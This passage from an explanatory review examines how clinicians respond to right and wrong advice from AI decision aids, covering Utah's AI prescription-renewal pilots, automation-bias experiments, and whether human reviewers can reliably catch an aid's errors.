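For clinicians in the comparison group, the software ran without showing its ratings. About 40% of their visits ended with a red rating, compared with about 20% where clinicians could see the ratings and respond. This shows that clinicians who saw the ratings changed their notes or plans, but a red rating doesn't prove a mistake, and they may have given in to some false alarms. To check a comment, the clinician has to compare it with the patient in the room and with local guidelines. A green rating also deserves caution, because the model has only the information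 the clinician typed. If the clinician didn't notice that a child was breathing fast, the plan may still be rated green.

### Utah: from deciding to sampling

These systems all leave the treatment decision to a clinician, but in the Utah pilots, AI takes over that decision in stages. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams and gels.

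To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares the prescription with a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. If everything falls within its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The software may not change a dose or handle controlled substances. Nolla's software scores acne from photographs of the face from five angles, combines the score with the patient's medical history, and picks one of eight topical drugs.

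| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Of every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Of every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Of a sample, afterwards | 5–10%, monthly | At least 10%, monthly |

The Doctronic stages come from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), except for the limit, which the office later changed from 250 patients in total to 250 prescriptions per medication group. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

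In the first stage, a physician sees the information the AI has gathered and its recommendation, and must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In results from Doctronic's first five months, all from this stage, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would want more information on about 65 of 720 recommended renewals and consider about 87 of 280 referrals too cautious.

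Doctronic's data also give a higher figure, 97%, for the share of proposed renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so this review could only raise the rate of agreement. A fair test would also have a second physician check some of the renewals the first had approved, to look for missed problems. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about the AI's judgment, but the reviewers worked from its account of the patient. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, two physicians could both agree with a mistaken recommendation.

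In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This answers the objection for the first stage, but in the later stages renewals go out before anyone has reviewed them. Doctronic offers a stronger reply in its proposal, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than what patients get now.

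About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The state has since removed butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list and begun an independent review.

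Nolla must meet two conditions before its physicians review less, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The AI and the reviewing physicians must agree at least 95% of the time, and the software must not miss any "hard stops", meaning patients it should have referred to a physician, such as those who are pregnant. In the first stage, two physicians review each prescription, which makes a careless approval less likely.

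A hundred patients are too few to show that the software rarely misses a reason for a hard stop. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have such a reason, and the software misses one in ten. The chance that it catches all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it could easily pass. Reviewers who approve whatever looks plausible would also raise the agreement rate, so their over-reliance on the software would help it qualify for less review.

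In the final stage, the physician's work resembles quality control in a factory. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong, and a physician reads a random 10%. On average the physician will see one of the 10 errors, and in about one month in three will see none. By the time the physician sees an error, the patient may have been using the drug for weeks. Sampling can show whether the error rate is rising if someone adds up the results over many months, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

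Other people then have to catch those errors. Pharmacists can refer a doubtful prescription to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. These safeguards work best for harm that somebody notices. A rash from an acne cream is obvious, and Nolla's drugs carry little risk. But a patient who renews a blood pressure drug that has stopped working may feel well, and neither the patient nor the pharmacist will have a reason to call a physician.

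## What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers who study how doctors respond to wrong treatment advice have to decide in advance what counts as wrong, because they can't observe how a patient would have done on another drug. Some ask experts to rate the available drugs for an invented patient. Others recommend doses so extreme that most specialists would refuse them, and others invent a disease and set its recovery rates.

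### Choosing an antidepressant

In an early experiment in August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). For each patient, five specialists had scored 24 drugs as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or one of the best (1).

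Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with it. The advice was a list of five drugs with a top recommendation. In eight of the 12 cases, the top drug was one of the best options. In the other four it was a poor one, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure. The researchers made up the advice and attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was.

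On average, the clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Right advice was twice as common as wrong advice, so its gains (2 × 0.027) nearly offset the loss from wrong advice (0.058), and the overall score with advice was 0.356.

The clinicians lost far more points by failing to follow good advice than by following bad advice. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 1 when it was right and 0.667 overall. Even when the top drug was wrong, the list included other reasonable choices.

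Some recommendations came with an explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the advice. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered the average score to 0.262. The average was 0.298 for wrong advice without one, but the experiment did not establish that adding the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

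One result raises doubts about how carefully some participants answered. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar. Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Since two-thirds of the recommendations were for the best drugs, careful clinicians should have matched them more often even without looking at the advice. Perhaps these participants avoided the advice on purpose, but Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media and paid with a gift card, so some people may have answered carelessly.

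### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors read written cases of sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They saw no advice for some patients, and for others they saw either what other doctors had prescribed or a dose recommended by the AI Clinician, with or without an explanation.

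Fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's dose and by 70 ml when they saw their colleagues' doses, but only the AI's effect was statistically significant. The AI and the colleagues suggested different doses, so this doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues. A doctor who moves 40% of the way towards any suggestion will shift by 80 ml if the AI's dose is 200 ml away from what they would have given, and by 40 ml if the colleagues' dose is 100 ml away. The experiment also doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

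The same research group later used some plainly dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four were safe and two were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

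Doctors also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's headline figure of 92% for rejected unsafe advice includes doctors who would have let the dose go ahead but wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Counting them is generous, because doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests probably had nothing to do with the AI.

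If 50 of a real system's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved like these would stop about 42 of the unsafe doses and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Most of their interventions would be unnecessary, though replacing one safe dose with another usually does little harm. They would probably catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where many wrong doses are less extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe may overstate how often doctors would step in.

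In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704. There was no clear increase in how much they looked at its explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not return to the chart or monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see that the AI's figure was far from theirs without rechecking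 anything.

### When results contradict the advice

Doctors who treat many similar patients can sometimes check an AI's advice against the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to a new drug. Half had the label "highly sensitive" and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The label made no difference to recovery in either experiment, and in the second experiment the drug made no difference either.

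| | Experiment 1, high label | Experiment 1, low label | Experiment 2, high label | Experiment 2, low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

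The physicians followed the labels, which produced results that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 high-label patients and 17 of the 30 low-label ones. At the true recovery rates, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. This gap arises entirely because the physician treated fewer low-label patients. To discover this, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both. If the physician had treated all the low-label patients, about seven more would have recovered.

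The ratings hardly differed between the two experiments, although the drug worked in one and was useless in the other. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, which was 70% both times, and forgotten to subtract the rate of recovery without treatment. In the second experiment they had plenty of evidence about that rate, since the average physician left about 19 low-label patients untreated, of whom about 13 would be expected to recover.

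That mistake has nothing to do with AI, but it can't explain why the physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for high-label patients. The label must have influenced their beliefs, either directly or through the evidence they collected.

Vinas and colleagues note that deferring to a classification may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the disease or the drug. This justifies the first few decisions well, but is less convincing for ratings given after 60 patients. The physicians had no patient histories, and the researchers relied on a survey platform and the participants' own word that they were doctors. No group saw the same labels from a human source, so the experiments also can't show how much the mention of AI mattered.

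### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

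Half the physicians got the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half got them with errors the researchers had planted in three. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

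The trial tested diagnostic reasoning on written cases. It did not test choices of treatment or what happens to patients.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group looked at ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

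But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the second group's lack of correct advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 75% on the three flawed cases, compared with 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. Wrong advice would then have lowered scores by 18 points, and the other 10 points of the gap would be the benefit of right advice. That benefit may be substantial, since KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk on this research, reports that language models can significantly improve physicians' diagnoses.

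*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with physicians who did not, a comparison that Qazi and colleagues left out. The AI ran in every consultation. When it was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and those who did not see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), a difference that was not statistically significant. On these figures, about seven in ten of the matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestion would have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the physicians and the AI.

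### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, have a different objection to the trial in Pakistan. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the gap need not be due to automation bias. A colleague's confident but mistaken note may mislead a doctor in the same way.

Evidence for this predates chatbots. In a simulator trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, participants started with a diagnosis that someone else had suggested. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, report that such a suggestion, right or wrong, led people to ask fewer questions and consider alternatives less systematically. Automation bias is thought to work in the same way, although no automation was involved here.

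To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show doctors the same errors in the same words and vary only whether they are attributed to an AI, a senior colleague or a textbook. A control group would get no advice. Suppose 80% of unaided doctors reach the right diagnosis, compared with 60% of those who read an error attributed to a colleague and 55% of those who read the same error attributed to an AI. The error attributed to the AI then lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, of which 20 come from the wrong information and 5 from the AI label. Recording which tests and references the doctors consulted would also show whether they searched less when they believed the advice came from an AI.

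In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how doctors respond to right and wrong advice about chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other hospital doctors eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors saw it labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from an experienced radiologist. Doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but they followed it about as often.

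This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label. It also had no textbook label and no group that worked without advice.

Other comparisons are less consistent:

- In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials, all the advice was right, and doctors were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI.
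- *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested students who were judging job applicants' CVs. They scored 68% without advice and 58% with wrong advice, counting advice labelled as an AI's and as a human's together. Over right and wrong advice combined, they scored 67% with the AI label and 70% with the human one, so the label seems to have made little difference.
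- Staal and colleagues (Zwaan among them) gave medical interns referral letters in which a family doctor suggested a diagnosis. Wrong suggestions did not lower the interns' accuracy, although interns who saw any suggestion considered fewer alternatives. With 39 interns in the main analysis, the experiment was small.

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) call the question unsettled in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. They cite an experiment outside medicine in which people penalised machine experts more than human experts for the same error rate.

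We can learn little about experienced doctors from studies of students and interns, so the X-ray experiment deserves the most weight. It suggests that much of the gap in Pakistan would have appeared with any trusted source. But chatbots and colleagues also differ in how they give advice. A chatbot writes long, fluent answers and may sound just as sure when it is wrong, while a colleague may hesitate. The X-ray experiment changed only the label and kept the wording the same, so it could not measure the effect of this difference.

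Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument is about what causes the errors. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague's note would have misled the doctor too, but the cause matters more for prevention. If doctors give in to any confident suggestion, requiring them to write down their own diagnosis first may do more good than a course on the weaknesses of AI.

### Right advice that clinicians don't use

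*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve American doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Yet *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the model, GPT-4, did well on the same task by itself. The doctors may have rejected its right answers or asked it questions that did not bring those answers out. Only the first is under-reliance as defined here. *AI Consilium* also cites 2026 reviews in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, though the results varied widely.

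In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first made their own diagnosis from images of the ear, and this diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 96% of them. In the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors rejected it more often than residents did, but their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

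Clinicians treating real patients also leave good advice unused. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which a language model issued when a clinician's notes suggested a mistake. They rated 92% of the model's outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| What the clinician did | Alerts |
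|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since 232 clinicians had ignored the advice, at least 484 of these decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Many of them probably made the easy change but not the important one.

The experts may have judged the clinicians too harshly, because they were reviewing written records, while a clinician may have known that a patient could not afford a test or had already refused a drug. The opposite failure, following bad advice, can't have been common in this sample, because only 42 of the 1,000 outputs contained any. These figures cover only red alerts, so they don't show what happened when the model missed a mistake and gave no warning.

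Algorithm aversion is one explanation for under-reliance. It is strongest among trained experts, including physicians, according to a Medical Economics report on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment only partly fit this explanation, since they thought less of the AI's advice but followed it anyway.

### Which errors clinicians catch

Doctors caught most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward. They did much worse when advice was wrong but plausible. The 2023 paper by Nagendran and colleagues cites a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot, were mostly nurses. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected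 about 16% of the right ones.

These figures come from different tasks and different kinds of clinician, so they don't prove that the size of the error explains the gap. The doctors in the simulated ward also had the advantage of choosing their own doses before seeing the AI's.

The X-ray experiment allows a closer comparison because the same doctors saw several kinds of error. Wrong advice did the most damage in two cases where the disease was in a place that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors had to look carefully at a part of the image that the advice gave them no reason to examine in order to catch the error.

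Individual doctors differed widely too. Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% made a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times. Neither experience nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled. Some doctors would have made the same mistakes without advice, so the figures overstate how many the advice misled.

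Clinical training seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Persuasive explanations of wrong answers misled laypeople most. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

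The way advice is presented can affect how often clinicians follow it when it is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians followed a wrong diagnosis in 25 to 31% of cases when the model gave its standard answer. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first entry in 63 to 80% of cases. Physicians may have taken the list as a sign that the model had already considered the alternatives, rather than as a reason for doubt.

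*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, an experiment from 2012, tested whether a run of good advice makes doctors less careful. Residents read written cases with suggested diagnoses, and those who had first seen a series of correct suggestions later accepted no more wrong ones than those who had not. The series was short, though, and may not have produced the complacency that could develop over months of working with a reliable system.

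## Can a human reviewer catch the aid's errors?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to review an algorithm's output, and found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such review works. Yet the usual argument for using an imperfect aid is that a person has the final say, and will notice and overrule the software when it is wrong.

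The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can tell when the aid is wrong.
2. The reviewer has the time and the motive to check.
3. The reviewer errs on different cases from the aid.
4. The reviewer keeps the skill to judge without the aid.

### Telling when the aid is wrong

Some of the best evidence that human reviewers can catch an aid's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

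The staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so they had evidence they could use to recognize a bad score. Reviewers do much worse when they have no evidence that contradicts the aid. For example, clinicians often accept wrong advice that looks plausible, and the judge in the Dane County trial showed no sign of skill at choosing which recommendations to override.

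Reviewers might learn from experience where an aid tends to fail, but only if they find out about its errors.

| Decision | What can reveal an error | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | A missed hearing or new arrest | Weeks or months | What a jailed person would have done |
| Biopsy | Another stain or a colleague's opinion | Days | A cancer that nobody suspected, until the disease appears |
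| Dose in intensive care | Blood pressure and other signs | Hours | Whether another dose would have worked better |
| Antidepressant | Symptoms and side effects | Weeks | Whether another drug would have worked better |

Partial feedback can be worse than slow feedback, because a reviewer can learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a judge jails 20 people the tool recommended releasing, and 17 of them would have stayed out of trouble. The same judge releases 20 people the tool recommended jailing, and police arrest four of them again. The judge sees the four mistaken releases but not the 17 mistaken jailings. The judge will therefore learn to be harsher, although most of the lenient overrides were right and most of the harsh ones were wrong.

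Pathologists can get better feedback, but they have to ask for it. If an aid misses one cancer in 50 and a pathologist sees 200 cancers a year, the aid will miss about four. The pathologist will learn of a miss only by spotting the cancer unaided, ordering another test or hearing later that the patient has cancer. Four cases a year are too few for the pathologist to learn what kinds of cancer the aid tends to miss.

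Grading errors are even harder to catch, because a second opinion may not settle which grade is right. Browning and colleagues cite agreement on prostate cancer grades of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So if a colleague rejects the aid's grade, that is only weak evidence that the aid was wrong.

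### Time and motive to check

People check when they expect to find mistakes. In the *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés, some with recommendations from an AI whose quality they knew. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that recruiters whose AI was right about 75% of the time outperformed those whose AI was right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with the more accurate one worked faster and delegated more.

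This supports the premise for poor aids but undermines it for good ones. The benefit of a check is roughly the chance that the aid is wrong multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, so it shrinks as errors become rarer, while the check takes just as long. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking all nine lines of a financial statement takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time overall only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of statements contain an error. When the researchers gave these figures to an AI reviewer, it switched from checking nothing to checking everything at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

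A missed cancer is far worse than losing 10 hours, so a pathologist should keep checking even when the aid's error rate is much lower. But the pathologist spends the extra minutes, and most of the benefit goes to the patient. The hospital could try to give the pathologist more reason to check by paying a bonus for each correct report. Suppose a check always finds the error and takes effort that the pathologist values at $5. The bonus then has to be large enough that the improved chance of earning it is worth $5.

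| The aid is wrong on | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 slide in 10 | $50 |
| 1 slide in 100 | $500 |
| 1 slide in 1,000 | $5,000 |

The hospital would pay this bonus on almost every slide, because almost every report would be correct even without a check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general result: if people's pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

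Hospitals don't pay pathologists this way, and professional pride may keep people checking when money would not. But reviewers need to find an error occasionally to sustain that pride, and with a very good aid they may go months without finding one. Fear of blame is no more reliable, since following a recommendation can protect a person from blame, as Albright argues about Kentucky's judges.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested whether people check an AI's advice more carefully when the decision is serious. In the study, 52 online workers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell too far below 75%. The other read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50,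 with a target of 90%.

With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each picture than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate. It also made more mistakes on the pictures that the AI got wrong, though people may have made some of those mistakes without the AI. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

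In Johnson's low-stakes condition, each additional standard deviation of decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer by 3.09. With high stakes, the multiplier fell to about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time made almost no difference. These estimates don't support Johnson's stronger conclusion that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

It's also unclear whether the stakes felt different to the participants, because both groups gave the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5 for importance. The participants were not experts, and the most they could lose was a few pounds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high stakes increase over-reliance, but it doesn't support the hope that people will check well just because a decision matters.

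Reviewers of a reliable aid may be less passive than the incentive argument implies. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people depended more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability warranted. Such reviewers may override too many correct outputs while missing the rare wrong ones.

### Different errors and shared errors

A second reader is most useful when the two readers miss different cases. Suppose 1,000 biopsies contain cancer, and the pathologist and the aid each miss 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the aid will also miss a tenth of the pathologist's 100, so together they will miss only 10 cancers, or 1%.

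That figure depends on two assumptions: that the misses really are independent, and that somebody acts whenever either of the two raises an alarm.

| Assumption | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, every alarm acted on | 10 (1%) |
| Half of each party's misses are shared, every alarm acted on | 50 (5%) |
| All misses are shared | 100 (10%) |
| Independent misses, but the pathologist rejects 4 in 10 correct flags | 46 (4.6%) |
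| As in the previous row, and the pathologist drops 3 in 10 correct suspicions when the aid finds nothing | 73 (7.3%) |

Even slightly related errors make a large difference. If *r* is the correlation between the two parties' misses, then

share missed by both = 0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

A correlation of 0.2 raises the share from 1% to 2.8%, nearly three times as much.

Acting on every alarm also leads to more unnecessary tests. If the reviewer and the aid each wrongly suspect cancer in 10% of healthy patients, and these errors are independent too, 19% of healthy patients will face further tests.

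In the FDA's evidence, the Galen Second Read software flagged most of the cancers that pathologists had missed. But in the separate reader study, pathologists corrected only about a third of their missed positive slides after the software reviewed them.

People and software often make the same errors because they use the same evidence. A judge and a risk score both rely on the criminal record. A pathologist and a neural network use the same stained tissue, so neither can find a tumour that the biopsy needle missed.

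Shared evidence can also make people too confident if they treat the AI's advice as independent when it rests partly on what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake *correlation neglect*. Suppose a pathologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of cancer, then sees oddly shaped glands that multiply the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance. The aid then raises an alarm because of the same glands. The alarm adds no new evidence, but a pathologist who counts it as new will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%.

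In Amin and colleagues' model, a moderately informative AI can make a person's decisions worse, although it would never do so if the person correctly combined its information with their own. The risk is greatest when the AI's information largely repeats the person's own.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

People and AI together should beat either alone if they make different errors and people know which of the two to believe. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test this. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

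Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated this work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments. Almost none of these were in their first meta-analysis. The results are in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 is half the typical spread between participants' scores.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
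| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row for 2026 uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen different kinds of task. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. This bias is probably too small to explain the whole gap in large experiments, but it could explain some of it.

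The newer analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it doesn't apply directly to the PSA or to most pathology software. The earlier analysis is more relevant to those tools. Results varied widely in both analyses, so an average loss doesn't rule out a gain in a particular laboratory.

Studies of physicians fit the same pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 101 American physicians advised on real consultation cases. They did better with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, though some who had access never opened it. Those who used AI did better than those who did not, but the physicians chose whether to use it, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

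*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested review more directly. A Google system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced physician then read the transcript, edited the draft and either approved the message or asked to see the patient. The approved decisions were better than when a nurse practitioner, a physician assistant or a less experienced physician did the interviews and drafting under the same rules. But the physician's review did not reliably improve the AI's diagnoses, and most of the benefit seems to have come from better drafts.

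### Keeping the skill to judge

A reviewer who can catch errors today may lose the ability after years of relying on an aid. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they turned it on or off according to the date of the examination.

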